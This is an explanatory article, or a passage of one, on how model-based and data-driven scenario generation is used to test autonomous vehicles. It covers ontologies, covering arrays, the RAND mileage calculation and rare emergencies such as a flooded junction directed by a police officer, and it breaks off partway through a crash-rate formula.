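# Model-based and data-driven scenario generation for testing autonomous vehicles, and the problem of rare emergencies

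## What is a test scenario, and why generate one instead of waiting for it on the road?

Scenario generation means building simulated traffic to test autonomous vehicles, which steer, brake and accelerate without a human driver. Engineers describe a short stretch of traffic, run the driving software through it on a computer and check whether the software handles the situation. Some build the traffic from written knowledge about roads and driving, others from recordings of real traffic. The method spread in the second half of the 2010s, after researchers had worked out how far a fleet would have to drive on public roads before anyone could draw conclusions about deaths from its record. The main difficulty is that the dangerous events testers care about most seldom happen, so testers know the least about them.

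### Scenes, scenarios and the conditions a vehicle is built for

Most of the vocabulary comes from the Technical University of Braunschweig. In 2015 Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues, in *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*, defined a scene as a snapshot of the fixed surroundings, everything that moves or could move, what each participant can perceive and do, and the relations among them all. The snapshot can be complete only in a simulator, because any observer on a real road has a partial view. A scenario is a sequence of such scenes over time, starting from an initial scene. Ulbrich and colleagues picture the possible futures of an initial scene as a tree, in which each scenario is one path. Adding pass-fail criteria to a scenario makes it a test case. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*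 (2026) still uses these definitions. There is less agreement about how long a scenario lasts, but Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020), in *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, put it at about ten seconds in their experience.

ASAM, which maintains a common file format for scenarios, calls the vehicle under test the ego vehicle in its glossary, *Terms and definitions*. Any other simulated vehicle is a background vehicle. In a closed-loop simulation, the background vehicles react to the ego vehicle, so the tester sets the starting conditions and the ego vehicle's actions help determine which path through the tree the run takes.

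An autonomous vehicle only has to handle its operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. Riedmaier and colleagues give an example of a severely limited domain, a few hundred metres of one particular road in good visibility. Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues (2023) report in *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* that an EU implementing regulation, which took effect in August 2022, prescribes a minimum set of test scenarios wherever they are relevant to the system's domain. Developers have to find any scenarios beyond that minimum themselves.

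### One cut-in at three levels of detail

A safety expert wants to discuss a scenario in words, while a simulator needs numbers. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, dealt with this by defining three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary but consistent language, such as: "On a motorway, a car in the neighbouring lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane, ahead of it." A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario picks one value from every range, and only at this level can a simulator run it. (Later authors added a machine-readable "abstract" level between functional and logical.)

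The table gives illustrative numbers for the cut-in. Time to collision is the number of seconds until contact if both cars keep their speed and course. Here it equals the gap divided by the closing speed. The last row gives the smallest constant deceleration that avoids contact if the ego vehicle brakes immediately. It equals the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap.

| | Logical scenario | Concrete: harmless | Concrete: demanding | Concrete: hopeless |
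|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's speed | 25–35 m/s | 25 m/s | 30 m/s | 35 m/s |
| Other car's speed | 20–35 m/s | 35 m/s | 22 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Gap as it enters the lane | 5–60 m | 50 m | 16 m | 5 m |
| Duration of lane change | 2–6 s | 5 s | 3 s | 2 s |
| Time to collision | | none, the gap grows | 2 s | 0.33 s |
| Braking needed | | none | 2 m/s² | 22.5 m/s² |

A car on dry asphalt can brake at roughly 8 to 10 m/s², so no software could prevent the crash in the last column by braking. Riedmaier and colleagues would leave out the kind of cut-in shown in the first column, because a distant car that is pulling away does not challenge the ego vehicle. The useful cases are those in between, such as the demanding case, where an ego vehicle that takes one second to react has only 8 metres left and must brake twice as hard, at 4 m/s².

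With steps of 1 m/s, 1 metre and half a second, this logical scenario yields 11 × 16 × 56 × 9 = 88,704 concrete scenarios, or about ten days of simulated driving at ten seconds each. Halving every step raises the count to 1.2 million. The example has just one background vehicle, on a dry, straight, otherwise empty road. Each further parameter, such as one for rain, a bend or a second car, multiplies the total again.

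The same example shows the difference between whether a generator can produce a scenario, how often it does so, and how often the scenario occurs in real traffic. A gap of 3 metres lies outside the range in the table, so sampling will never produce it; in probability terms, it is outside the generator's support. A gap of 5 metres with a closing speed of 15 m/s lies inside, but only 9 of the 88,704 combinations have it, so a tester who draws at random may run out of computing time before drawing one. A tester who draws all gaps equally often also doesn't learn how often real drivers leave only 5 metres. That takes a probability distribution over each range, which Menzel and colleagues allow for but do not require.

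### How far a fleet would have to drive

Manufacturers had established the safety of driver-assistance systems by driving many test kilometres. By the mid-2010s it was becoming clear that this would not work for vehicles without a driver. In Germany, Wachenfeld and Winner spoke of an "approval trap", a phrase that Steimle, Menzel and Maurer take up in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021). The calculation people usually cite, of how many test miles would be enough, comes from *Driving to Safety*, an April 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute.

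Their simplest case assumes a perfect record. Let R be the chance of a death in any one mile. (Kalra and Paddock use the letter for the opposite, the chance of no death.) The chance of driving N miles without a death is then (1 − R)^N. A tester who wants confidence C that the true rate is below R must drive so far that a fleet with rate R would come through without a death only with probability 1 − C:

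(1 − R)^N = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − R). For a very small R, ln(1 − R) is almost exactly −R, and so

N = −ln(1 − C) / R

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109) to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

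Even a test of 275 million miles without a death does a poor job of distinguishing a somewhat safer fleet from one as deadly as human drivers. The test is designed so that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass 5% of the time. A fleet 20% safer would pass only 9% of the time, because it too would probably have a death along the way. Kalra and Paddock calculate that detecting a 20% improvement, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of noticing the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Riedmaier and colleagues cite a German estimate of 6.6 billion kilometres for a system that drives only on motorways.

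Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot supply the evidence before release, and they named simulation and scenario testing among the possible supplements. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) credits their report with starting the shift to scenario-based testing from 2017. The press overstated their conclusion. Fortune (2016), for example, wrote that self-driving cars "can't be tested enough hours to determine their safety". A blog post in reply, *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, objects to that reading and adds that a car ten times better than human drivers would need far fewer test miles. The formula supports this, giving such a car about a 74% chance of finishing the 275 million miles without a death. The post concedes, however, that the first cars would not be that good.

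Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has nearly covered the distance. It had reached 271 million miles by September 2026, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). Waymo puts the reduction at 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), which implies roughly 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study found a similar pattern over some 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes instead of 203, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

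Road mileage can settle the question of crashes and injuries long before it settles the question of deaths. Kalra and Paddock's results already showed this for injuries, where their no-failure figure was only 3.9 million miles. Waymo's total does not refute their conclusion about deaths, because Waymo drove most of those miles in service, and the calculation was about establishing safety beforehand. The formula also assumes a constant rate, but a fleet's software changes many times over such a distance, and strictly, each major update restarts the count. The 1.09 figure is an average over all US roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, so it is a doubtful benchmark for taxis in a few cities.

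Scenario-based testing saves distance by leaving out the uneventful driving that fills most of any journey. But each test result describes only one situation, so even a thousand passed cut-in tests cannot establish a death rate on the road. That also requires knowing how often each situation arises, which Riedmaier and colleagues count among the key challenges of the approach.

### Rare emergencies

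A rare emergency is a dangerous event so infrequent that recordings contain few or no examples of it. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic example of a child running into the lane after a ball. Why such events are missing matters to anyone who wants to generate them.

Some rare emergencies may have a dozen examples in a crash database, enough to prove that they happen but too few to show how they vary. Others are missing from the tester's recordings, but an engineer could easily describe them. For example, a sofa could slide off a trailer on a slip road just as an ambulance comes up from behind. There are also emergencies that nobody has imagined. Nobody can give an example of one in advance, because an emergency that someone can describe has already been imagined, and a rule can describe it too.

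Whether an event appears in the data depends on the recording, and recordings cover few miles compared with all traffic. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles each year, so an event that happens once in ten million miles occurs about 300,000 times a year. Yet a recording of one million miles has a 90% chance of containing no such event. If an event is absent from a million recorded miles, a tester using the mileage formula can conclude with 95% confidence only that it happens less than about three times per million miles, which could still mean almost nine million occurrences a year. Zhou and colleagues call this problem the "curse of rarity", a term they take from Liu and Feng. Crash records reduce the problem because they contain only events already identified as dangerous, but they leave out the ordinary driving that would show how rare those events are.

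### Two families of methods, or three

*What Will Happen Next* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper about simulating emergencies in ten fields from chemical plants to driving, sorts existing scenario generation methods into two families. Model-based methods build scenarios from explicit knowledge, such as equations or rules. One example in the paper constructs motorway scenes from an ontology, a machine-readable list of the kinds of things in a domain, their properties and the relations allowed between them. Data-driven methods take scenarios from recordings, or from a statistical model fitted to recordings. Another example in the paper, from this second family, merges accident data with video observations of traffic.

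Ding and colleagues divide scenario generation methods into three groups by the information they use. Data-driven methods use only collected data. Knowledge-based methods add outside rules and correspond roughly to the model-based family. Adversarial methods use the ego vehicle's responses to search for behaviour by other road users that makes it fail. Separating this third group is reasonable because neither rules nor recordings contain feedback from the vehicle under test. But an adversarial search also needs a space to search in, which comes from either ranges set by an expert or a model of recorded traffic. It is therefore more natural to treat adversarial generation as a technique applied on top of the other two than as a third source of scenarios.

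Other surveys classify the methods differently. Schütt and colleagues use six categories based on inputs and outputs, such as extracting scenarios from recordings and exploring the ranges of a given logical scenario. Zhou and colleagues separate "AI-assisted" methods from traditional ones, which may start from knowledge or data. The categories also overlap in practice. To extract cut-ins from a recording, someone must first write a rule for what counts as a cut-in, and the ranges in a logical scenario may come from an expert while the probabilities come from measurements.

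Diffusion models are the hardest to classify. These are neural networks that learn to turn random noise into new examples resembling their training data. Ding and colleagues list them under data-driven generation, while Zhou and colleagues count them as AI-assisted. Hu and colleagues list DiffScene, which combines a diffusion model with adversarial optimisation, first among their model-based methods. Three of DiffScene's four creators also co-wrote the survey by Ding and colleagues, whose categories would make the diffusion model data-driven and the optimisation adversarial. Part of the difficulty is that "model" in "model-based" means a description that a person wrote, while in machine learning it means something that a computer fitted to examples.

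### The two-sided argument

Hu and colleagues argue that model-based and data-driven methods both have difficulty generating emergencies "beyond existing patterns", because preset rules constrain model-based methods and the distribution of the original data restricts data-driven ones. They give this as the reason for their own system, which uses large language models instead.

They make the argument in one sentence of their review of earlier work and cite nothing to support it. Their experiments do not test it either. They compare their system with three language models used on their own, but not with an ontology, a generator fitted to driving data or an adversarial search. The only conventional simulator they examine is for urban rail, and they judge it from screenshots. The argument is still plausible on its face, and the earlier cut-in example illustrates its first half on a small scale,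 because a written range rules out the 3-metre gap.

The word "difficult" is ambiguous here. It could mean that a method can never produce the event, which a single counterexample would refute. It could also mean that the method would take too long, which depends on how much computing power is available, or that it would produce the event with the wrong frequency, which matters to someone estimating a death rate but hardly at all to someone looking for faults. Rules and recordings may also fail in different ways. A rule that only allows gaps of 5 metres or more excludes a 3-metre gap, whereas a smooth curve fitted to recorded gaps may give it a small but positive probability even if no recorded driver ever came that close. Hu and colleagues list DiffScene first among the methods they criticise for relying on preset rules, but the criticism fits it badly. DiffScene is a diffusion model and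 learns traffic patterns from training examples, so its likelier weakness is the one they attribute to data-driven methods.

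## How do ontologies and written rules produce test scenarios?

The simplest way to build test scenarios from written knowledge is to list the elements of traffic and have a computer combine them. Engineers at Braunschweig tried this for an unmanned truck that was to follow a maintenance vehicle along the hard shoulder of German motorways and shield road workers from traffic. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2016) combined 37 possible malfunctions with 144 scenes in a database. (The paper gives the number of scenes as 145, but its totals fit 144.) The result was 5,328 events for each of the truck's four operating modes, which filtering cut to between 344 and 377 for each mode.

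Some of the discarded events were impossible, such as the truck failing to recognise an object on the hard shoulder when there is no object there. Many more were irrelevant. For example, half the events in each automated mode had the truck moving at 80 km/h, although those modes only go up to 10 km/h.

The impossible events arose because a database stores entries without their meaning. It does not connect "object not recognised" with the presence of an object, so the engineers had to add that knowledge as exceptions in the filter. In *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017) concluded that this approach would not scale to vehicles with a wider range of tasks. It also hid assumptions that should be explicit in a safety argument. The researchers replaced the database with an ontology.

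### From road-building guidelines to traffic scenes

Much of the necessary knowledge already existed in writing. German guidelines specify how to lay out a motorway and where to put markings, barriers and signs. The description of the vehicle under test limits which scenes are needed, since a truck that only uses the hard shoulder only needs scenes that have one. Experts add how the separate guidelines depend on each other, for instance that speed limits for individual lanes require at least three lanes in each direction. They also add the ways in which real roads depart from the guidelines, and any unlikely objects they consider worth including.

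An ontology keeps general concepts apart from particular facts. The general part, called the terminological box, holds statements such as "every truck is a vehicle". The particular part, called the assertional box, describes one scene, in which object x is a truck and is behind object y. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*, use a notation in which these statements become:

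Truck ⊑ Vehicle (terminological)

Truck(x), behind(x, y) (assertional)

A reasoner, a program that draws logical conclusions, can then deduce that x is a vehicle and can also detect contradictions. Driving software that uses an ontology fills the assertional box with facts from its sensors and works out what follows. Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer's program works in the opposite direction, starting from the general part and writing out every particular scene that part allows.

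The program works through five layers: the road, its signs and barriers, temporary changes such as roadworks, vehicles and other objects, and the weather. The first version left out roadworks. The program begins by building every permitted road. The RQ 31 layout, for example, must have two lanes and a hard shoulder, and may have a barrier, an embankment or a speed limit. The program then works out which elements are to the left or right of each other. It divides each lane into a set number of positions, places vehicles on them in every possible way and discards arrangements that differ only by swapping identical cars.

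Once the vehicles are placed, the reasoner derives their manoeuvres from the relations between them, using a written rule for each manoeuvre. A car can change lanes to the left if there is a lane on that side and no vehicle in it beside or just ahead of the car. A car approaches the one ahead in its lane if it is faster, and falls back if it is slower. One arrangement of vehicles therefore yields several scenes, one for each combination of manoeuvres.

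Finally, the program removes combinations that break a rule, such as a truck overtaking where a sign forbids it. Engineers can decide how strict this step is. Two cars moving into the same gap would be invalid in a catalogue of normal driving, but Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer would keep the scene in a catalogue of critical scenes.

Their ontology for German motorways had 284 classes, 762 logical axioms and 75 rules. For a single three-lane road in good weather with three vehicles, it produced 1,016 scenes. If each lane had three positions, three identical cars could occupy them in 84 ways, so each arrangement would allow about twelve combinations of manoeuvres on average. The program also generated 652 roads without traffic. If each of these allowed as many scenes as the three-lane example, there would be about 660,000 scenes in total, not counting variations in weather.

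These are opening scenes described in words. Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer evaluated them by counting them, and nobody ran driving software through them. They claim that the method makes reviewing easier, because an engineer can check 75 rules and a few hundred concepts instead of the catalogue generated from them.

### A sixth layer

Schuldt's doctoral thesis introduced the model with four layers. Bagschik and his co-authors expanded these to five, and researchers connected with PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway automation, added a sixth. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) then extended the model to cities and specified which layer each thing belongs in, since earlier versions had moved objects between layers.

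| Layer | Bagschik and colleagues, motorways | Scholtes and colleagues, all roads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road layout | Roads, markings, signs and traffic lights |
| 2 | Signs, markings and barriers | Buildings, trees, guardrails and other roadside structures |
| 3 | Changes lasting up to a day | Temporary changes, with no fixed time limit |
| 4 | Vehicles, other objects and manoeuvres | Everything that moves or could move |
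| 5 | Weather and its effects | Weather, light and the state of the road surface |
| 6 | | Traffic-light states, radio messages, network coverage |

A tree belongs to layer 2 while it stands at the roadside, layer 4 while it is falling, and layer 3 once it lies across the road.

The sixth layer covers information that vehicles and roadside equipment exchange digitally. In one example, a building hides a car that is about to turn left across the ego vehicle's path, but the car announces the turn by radio, so a description without the message would be incomplete. Scholtes and colleagues consider the layer particularly important when a message differs from what is physically there, because it lets a tester describe false warnings as well as true ones.

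The six-layer model sorts the elements of a scenario but doesn't generate scenarios by itself. Westhofen and colleagues turned it into a formal ontology that anyone can download. The more elements such an ontology contains, the more nonsensical combinations a program can produce from them. Cui, Dicheva and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving Systems*, wrote more than 200 constraints for their ontology. One rules out pedestrian crossings on motorways, and another a speed limit of 110 km/h at a roundabout.

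### Turning a traffic rule around

A catalogue of scenes does not tell the tester what the ego vehicle ought to do in each one. At the University of Warwick, Bruto da Costa, Irvine and colleagues (2024), in *Ontology-based Scenario Generation for Automated Driving Systems Verification and Validation*, therefore start from a traffic rule and construct a scene in which it applies. They first translate the rule into logic by hand. One of their examples forbids a car to drive forward when there is a pedestrian ahead in its lane:

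car(c) ∧ pedestrian(p) ∧ lane(l) ∧ drive(d) ∧ isOn(c, l) ∧ isOn(p, l) ∧ isFrontOf(p, c) → mustNot(c, d)

The first four terms say what the letters stand for. The next three describe the situation, and the term after the arrow is the duty. Bruto da Costa and colleagues then exchange the situation and the duty:

car(c) ∧ pedestrian(p) ∧ lane(l) ∧ drive(d) ∧ mustNot(c, d) → isOn(c, l) ∧ isOn(p, l) ∧ isFrontOf(p, c)

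One program creates a car, a pedestrian and a lane with no relations between them, and asserts that the car must not drive forward. The reasoner then infers that the car and the pedestrian are both in the lane, with the pedestrian in front of the car, which is the scene the tester needs.

The exchange is logically invalid. A car may have to stop for a red light when no pedestrian is there, so the duty to stop does not prove that a pedestrian is present. This is harmless if the aim is only to construct one situation in which the rule applies, but it means that each rule produces the situation its drafters had in mind.

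Bruto da Costa and colleagues also applied the method to the duty to stop for pedestrians at a crossing, found in both the UK Highway Code and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The resulting scenario has a pedestrian on the crossing 10 to 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. They assumed this distance, which the law does not specify, and it largely determines how hard the test is. A car travelling at 30 mph has to brake at 4.5 m/s² to stop within 20 metres, but at 9 m/s², close to the limit on dry asphalt, to stop within 10.

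Some rules cover a sequence of actions. To overtake, a driver must meet one set of conditions before pulling out, another while passing and another before moving back in. For a sequence with n conditions, Bruto da Costa and colleagues propose n + 1 scenarios, one in which all the conditions hold and one for the failure of each condition. Their worked example combines two failures: a car behind the ego vehicle starts to overtake just as the ego vehicle is about to pull out, and later the slower car being overtaken speeds up as the ego vehicle returns to its lane.

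People still have to translate the rules into logic by hand, partly because the Highway Code uses phrases such as "suitable gap" that someone must replace with a number. The demonstration covers a handful of rules, and Bruto da Costa and colleagues did not test a driving system with the results. Still, a scenario made this way has its own pass-fail criterion, which is whether the ego vehicle obeyed the rule.

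### From words to numbers

Menzel, Bagschik and colleagues (2019), in *From Functional to Logical Scenarios*, automated the conversion of the motorway ontology's worded scenes into parameters. Their tool takes a start scene and an end scene, looks up which parameters the simulator's file formats require for each word, and adds the constraints that the words imply, such as that a car approaching another must be the faster of the two. The tool writes the constraints to a separate file and picks a valid default value for every parameter, but it does not choose which other values to test.

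Combinatorial testing is a common way of making that choice, as Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner found in *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (2023). Suppose the road can be dry or wet and straight or curved, and the vehicle ahead can be a car or a truck. Testing everything takes eight tests, but four are enough to cover every pair of values:

| Surface | Road | Vehicle ahead |
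|---|---|---|
| Dry | Straight | Car |
| Dry | Curved | Truck |
| Wet | Straight | Truck |
| Wet | Curved | Car |

Any two columns contain all four possible combinations of their values, but half of the eight combinations of all three parameters, including a truck on a wet bend, go untested. Such a table is called a covering array. Its strength is the number of parameters whose combinations it covers, here two.

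The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Any two of them have 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, and each test covers only one of these, so covering every pair takes at least 25 tests. Covering every triple takes at least 5³ = 125.

These are lower limits, and NIST, the US standards institute, notes that the size of the smallest covering array is generally unknown. For ten parameters, 25 tests are too few, because each pair of values would have to occur exactly once. Any given test would then share its first value with four other tests, its second value with four different ones, and so on through all ten parameters. That would require 40 other tests, but there are only 24. Engineers use programs that search for small arrays, such as ACTS and PICT, which *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial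 Interaction Testing* (2026) lists among the available tools.

In this example, a random test has a 1 in 125 chance of including a crash that depends on three particular values. Running 125 random tests would include it with a probability of 63%, whereas an array of strength three always includes it. This guarantee covers only the listed values, not those in between, and does not indicate how often the combination occurs in traffic.

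### A comparison on emergency braking

In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), including Franz Wotawa of Graz University of Technology, examined whether such arrays find more failures than other methods. They tested two industrial prototypes of an automatic emergency-braking system. They built an ontology from the test protocols of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. The ontology describes the ego vehicle, one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians, with up to seven parameters for each. A program converted it into a list of parameters, values and constraints, such as a ban on overlapping positions.

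All the methods drew their tests from this list. A combinatorial tool produced one suite covering every pair of values and a much larger one covering every triple. Klück and colleagues also generated ten random suites, and ten more with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters the tests that came closest to a collision. Each genetic suite combined six runs of five generations, each starting from 40 tests. The simulator distinguished five types of crash: hitting the vehicle in front, and hitting either of the two pedestrians with the front or the side of the car.

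| Method | Tests per suite | System 1: tests with a crash | System 1: crash types per suite | System 2: tests with a crash | System 2: crash types per suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 978 | 3.7% | 4 | 7.9% | 5 |
| Every triple | 21,418 | 8.6% | 5 | 8.9% | 5 |
| Genetic algorithm | 897–1,024 | 20% | 2–5 | 42% | 3–4 |
| Random | 978 | 4.0% | 2–4 | 3.5% | 3–4 |

The genetic algorithm caused by far the most crashes, but many were of the same kind. On the first system, most involved the pedestrian who steps out from the right, sometimes from behind parked vehicles. Klück and colleagues explain that the algorithm found these crashes easily and then concentrated on similar tests. Covering every pair caused fewer crashes, but of more kinds. With a comparable number of tests, it found four of the five crash types on the first system and all five on the second. Only one of the ten genetic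 suites for the first system found all five, and none did for the second.

The results for triples are harder to interpret. That suite found every crash type on both systems, but it was about 22 times as large as the others. On the first system, only two of its 21,418 tests ended in a collision with the vehicle in front. On the second, 286 of its tests ended with the front of the car hitting the second pedestrian, while the 9,780 random tests produced none of these crashes. At the same rate, the random tests would have produced about 130. The two methods must have combined the ingredients very differently, so coverage of triples may not be the only reason for the gap.

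An average random suite covered 80% of all pairs and 34% of triples, compared with 100% and 42% for the combinatorial suite, which was designed to cover all pairs. On the first system, the two methods caused crashes about equally often. The combinatorial suite's main benefit was therefore that it reached the rarer crash types, but the evidence for this comes from only one such suite per system.

Klück and colleagues cite earlier work on servers and databases in which combinations of four to six parameters were enough to reveal all the faults, but they say the number for driving is still unknown. Their ontology described only moving objects and left out the road and its equipment, and they did not check the simulated crashes against real vehicles.

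### What moves the background vehicles

A concrete scenario fixes where the background vehicles start, but the test also needs a way to control them once it is running. The simplest is a script in which events trigger actions, such as "when the ego vehicle is 20 metres away, change lanes". Cui and colleagues consider scripts sufficient for simple tests, such as approaching a braking car from behind, but poorly suited to tests where several road users interact at once.

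Driver models replace the script with equations. In the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000, a car's acceleration depends on its speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed Δv:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, a the maximum acceleration, b a comfortable deceleration, s₀ the gap at a standstill and T the time gap the driver tries to keep. The quantity s* is the gap the driver wants at that moment, and the car brakes harder the further the real gap falls short of it.

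For example, take a driver with v₀ = 30 m/s, a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s², s₀ = 2 m and T = 1.5 s. If this driver is travelling at 25 m/s, 60 m behind a car doing 20 m/s, they brake at 1.4 m/s². If the engineer shortens T to 0.5 s, the same driver brakes at 0.4 m/s² and gets much closer.

In MOBIL, a widely used lane-changing model, a driver changes lanes if the gain in acceleration is greater than the disadvantage to the surrounding drivers multiplied by a politeness factor, and if the change would not force the new follower to brake harder than a set limit. An engineer can lower the politeness factor or raise the braking limit to produce a ruder cut-in. But a driver who follows these equations always sees the other vehicles and reacts at once, so ordinary settings rarely produce a crash between background vehicles.

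### Why test engineers use rules

One reason to start from written knowledge is that data from earlier vehicles may not exist. The hard-shoulder truck was the first vehicle of its type, so its developers had no fault records or field studies to learn from. They could still describe the road, the truck's functions and the ways each function might fail.

Rules also make tests traceable, because an engineer can show an assessor the guideline, law or expert judgement behind each scenario in the catalogue. If someone corrects a rule, the program can regenerate every scenario that depends on it. Westhofen and colleagues want engineers to justify even the choice of concepts, such as why the ontology distinguishes an electric scooter from a bicycle.

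Written rules also let an engineer hold the road and traffic constant while changing only the weather, or request a situation that no test vehicle has yet met. Menzel, Bagschik and colleagues add that engineers cannot tell from recordings alone which parts of the operational design domain they miss, because recordings contain only what the vehicle encountered. An ontology provides a list to check recordings against, although the list is only as complete as the ontology. For that reason, Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer recommended using their method alongside recordings. Their program gave every vehicle one position regardless of its length, so it could not generate two motorcycles riding next to a truck.

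## Which emergencies can a rule-based generator not produce?

A rule-based generator can fail to produce an emergency for three reasons. Its ontology may lack a concept for something in the scene, one of its rules may exclude the scene, or there may be so many scenes that the tester never runs this one. An invented example shows how these differ. Heavy rain has flooded a city junction. The traffic lights still work and the ego vehicle faces a red one, but a police officer standing in the road is waving its lane through. Under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an officer's directions take precedence over the lights, so the ego vehicle should drive on if the water is shallow enough.

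### Missing concepts

A rule-based generator with no concept of a police officer can only place an ordinary pedestrian at a junction. An engineer has to add the officer, a relation between the officer and the vehicles being directed, and a list of gestures such as "stop" and "drive on". A flood also needs its own concept, because a setting for rain or a wet road does not specify the depth of the water.

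Many ontologies leave out even simple things. Zipfl and colleagues compared 19 of them and found that only four could describe the condition of the road and only seven the environment, such as the weather. Even a small omission can exclude a whole class of emergencies. In the motorway ontology of Bagschik and colleagues, vehicles could be placed only in lanes, so the program could not put a broken-down car on the hard shoulder.

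*Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022), from the French government's transport directorate (DGITM), builds scenarios from the road and its signs, the ego vehicle's intended manoeuvre, an encounter with a police officer or emergency vehicle, and hazards such as bad weather, poor grip or a blocked view. Combining a junction with traffic lights, an officer's gesture and poor grip reproduces most of the flooded-junction scenario. The report does not specify the correct responses, partly because they may legitimately break ordinary traffic rules, for example by crossing a continuous line. This is a problem for generators that take their pass-fail criterion from a traffic rule, because a test based on the red-light rule would fail an ego vehicle that correctly obeyed an officer waving it through.

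### Rules that exclude real events

Even after an engineer adds the police officer, a rule can exclude the scene. To keep scenarios realistic, *BridgeGen* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) restricts pedestrians to crossings and vehicles to roads. If the engineer defines the officer as a kind of pedestrian, the officer cannot stand in the middle of the junction. Taken literally, the rule also excludes a child who runs into the lane after a ball. An exception for officers would fix the first case, but including the child means dropping the rule, because it describes how pedestrians should behave rather than how they do. Zipfl and colleagues make a similar point about right-of-way rules, which road users do not always obey.

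Rules about physics can also exclude emergencies. Hao and colleagues calculate friction from the wetness of the road, which their simulator, CARLA, measures from 0 to 100. Their formula sets friction to 0.6 whenever wetness is 40 or more, so a flooded road is no more slippery than a wet one. A car that aquaplanes has almost no grip, but the formula never makes a flooded road that slippery.

Two sensible rules can also conflict. In the notation used earlier, the red light and the officer might give:

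trafficLight(t) ∧ car(c) ∧ drive(d) ∧ isRed(t) ∧ controls(t, c) → mustNot(c, d)

officer(o) ∧ car(c) ∧ drive(d) ∧ wavesOn(o, c) → must(c, d)

At the flooded junction, the rules both require and forbid the car to drive forward. Bruto da Costa and colleagues call it a deadlock when interacting rules leave no permitted action, and they say that engineers then have to add to the rules. Here the red-light rule needs the added condition that no officer is directing the car. The engineer then has to state in every ordinary scene that there is no officer, because a reasoner does not infer this from a description that mentions none.

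Road-building guidelines cause similar gaps. They put barriers beside the road, so a program that builds roads only from the guidelines cannot produce a crumpled barrier lying across a motorway lane after a crash. An engineer who thinks of crash damage can write a rule for it without a recording, so Bagschik and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they write that only real-world data can identify layouts that depart from the guidelines. Still, recordings may well reveal departures that no engineer thought of.

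### Possible scenes that nobody runs

Suppose the engineer has added the concepts and corrected the rules. The officer can now be absent, signal "stop", signal "drive on" or face away. The road can be dry, wet, covered in puddles or flooded, and the light can be red, amber or green. This gives 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests are enough to cover every pair of values, which leaves out two thirds of the combinations. Such a suite might have separate tests for a red light at a flooded junction, an officer waving cars through a flood and an officer waving cars past a red light, but no test that combines all three conditions.

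Covering every triple takes all 48 tests and is certain to include the scene. But the most dangerous version has a fourth condition, a driver on the other road who still has a green light and follows it instead of the officer. If the crossing driver can be absent, obey the officer or follow the light, there are 144 combinations. Covering every triple still takes only 48 tests, which leaves 96 combinations untested. Testing all 144 would still leave out combinations with a fifth condition, such as darkness.

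Once somebody has thought of a particular combination of four parameters, covering it takes only one more test. An engineer can add that test to the suite by hand, or set the program to cover every combination of those four parameters and only pairs of the rest. It is hard to know which combinations deserve this. DGITM deliberately listed only a small part of what its method could generate, and it expects developers to produce fuller lists by combining the elements themselves.

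### Tests without frequencies

Even a suite that included every emergency would not give a crash rate. If p is how often a kind of scene occurs and f is the share of such scenes in which the ego vehicle crashes, then for n kinds of scene:

crash rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

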